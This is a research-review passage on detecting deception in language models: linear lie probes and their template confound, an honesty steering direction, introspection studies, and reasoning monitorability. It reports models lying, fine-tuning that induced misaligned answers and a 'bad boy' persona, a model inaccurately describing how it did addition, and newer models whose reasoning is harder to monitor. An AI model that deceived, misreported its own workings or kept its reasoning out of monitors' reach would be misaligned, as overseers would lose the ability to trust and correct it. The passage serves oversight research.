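It is still unclear why 6,000 similar examples of insecure code had such broad effects. One possibility is that a model which already behaves well in conversation can fit examples of good behaviour without changing much. It might only learn to ignore certain temptations. Unexplained insecure code is harder to reconcile with a helpful character, so training on it would change that character. This would fit the finding that training on insecure code did no such harm when users had asked for the code, since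 a helpful assistant would provide it. But nobody has tested this explanation on training with good behaviour and training with insecure code together.

### Whether one probe can cover many settings

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activity, for example to detect when the model is lying. A linear probe multiplies each dimension of the activity by a weight and adds up the results. If lying about chemistry and lying about history involve the same feature, a probe trained on one should detect the other.

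*Rift* (2026) reports this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each probe learned to distinguish honest answers from lies about 12 facts in one subject (geography, science or history) and was tested on the other two. Every probe ranked every lie above every honest answer. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the template instead of the deception.

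Suppose the training lies contain both a deception feature and a template feature, and the probe gives them weights of 1 and 3. Lies score 4 and honest answers score 0, so a threshold of 2 separates them. In a new setting without the template, a lie scores 1 and the probe misses it, while an honest answer that uses the template scores 3 and is flagged as a lie. The model has a general deception feature, but the probe is narrow because the two features always appeared together in its training lies. A probe's failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that a model has many separate mechanisms for lying, and its success within one template is weak evidence that the model has a single one.

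*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) treats getting a probe to work in new settings as a problem of choosing the right directions in the model's activity for it to read.

Better evidence for a general honesty direction comes from using it to change a model's behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found such a direction in Llama-3.3-70B, then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding the direction from the original model raised honesty to 74.6% or 79.4%, depending on the method, and roughly halved the misaligned answers. So the direction still had its effect after fine-tuning had greatly changed the model's behaviour. This doesn't show that a probe along the direction would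 catch a spontaneous lie, because a direction can influence honesty without being active every time the model is dishonest.

### What a model can report about itself

A model's account of its own mechanisms may be unreliable, though asking for one would be simpler than inspecting them. Even on Carruthers's thinnest definition, a module's inner workings are hidden from other systems. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition seems to fit this definition, because the model's explanation described carrying the 1, although it had used two separate pathways. Its training data presumably included many explanations of the schoolbook method, and it gave the usual one.

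The transformer architecture does not prevent a model from learning to describe its own mechanisms. When a model explains how it did a sum, its attention heads can read what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream during the calculation. The model could therefore have access to many intermediate results, but it would need to learn to turn them into an accurate description, and training on text written by people does little to reward that. On this view, models cannot report their mechanisms mostly because training has not taught them to.

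Researchers can test a model's self-reports by changing its internal state and asking about the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) did this by adding the activity pattern for a known concept to a model's own activity and checking whether its reports reflected the addition. The paper concludes that current models have at least a "limited, functional form of introspective awareness", but warns that the results may not carry over to more natural conditions without an inserted pattern.

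Later studies disagree about how much detail a model can report. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) holds that the ability does not depend on the content of the inserted concept, which suggests a general mechanism for detecting that something is unusual. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models can partly identify the concept. When models were asked which of nine concepts researchers had inserted, their responses carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the concept in all 24 conditions. Perfect identification would take 3.17 bits if the nine were equally likely ($\log_2 9$), so the models did much better than chance but were far from reliable.

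Yes-or-no reports deserve less trust, because in the same study inserting a concept also made models more likely to answer "yes" to confusing questions unrelated to introspection, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions this shift was larger than the shift on the introspective questions.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate, depend on that state, not rely on the model reading its own earlier output, and come from an internal representation *of* that state. The researchers altered a model's activity at one position in a text and asked the model which position, if any, had been altered. The visible text stayed the same, so the model could not find the answer by reading it. They conclude that, before answering, the model processes information about its internal state and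 regulates whether to express it.

None of these experiments tests whether a model can explain a procedure, which is what Claude 3.5 Haiku got wrong. Later layers can use a concept in the residual stream, but the steps that put it there may leave no record. Similarly, people can say what they see but not how their brains worked it out. Self-reports might therefore help an overseer learn what a model is representing long before they help explain how it reached a decision.

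A model's answers about values also depend on how the question is asked. Kutasov and colleagues asked a model trained on documents about the constitution what Claude believes and what it believed itself, and got different answers. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

Written reasoning can be more revealing, because the model produces it while working on a task. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for bad advice, the model mentioned characters other than ChatGPT more often in its reasoning, including a "bad boy" persona. This agrees with what they found inside GPT-4o. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore putting more work into monitors that read a model's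 activity directly.
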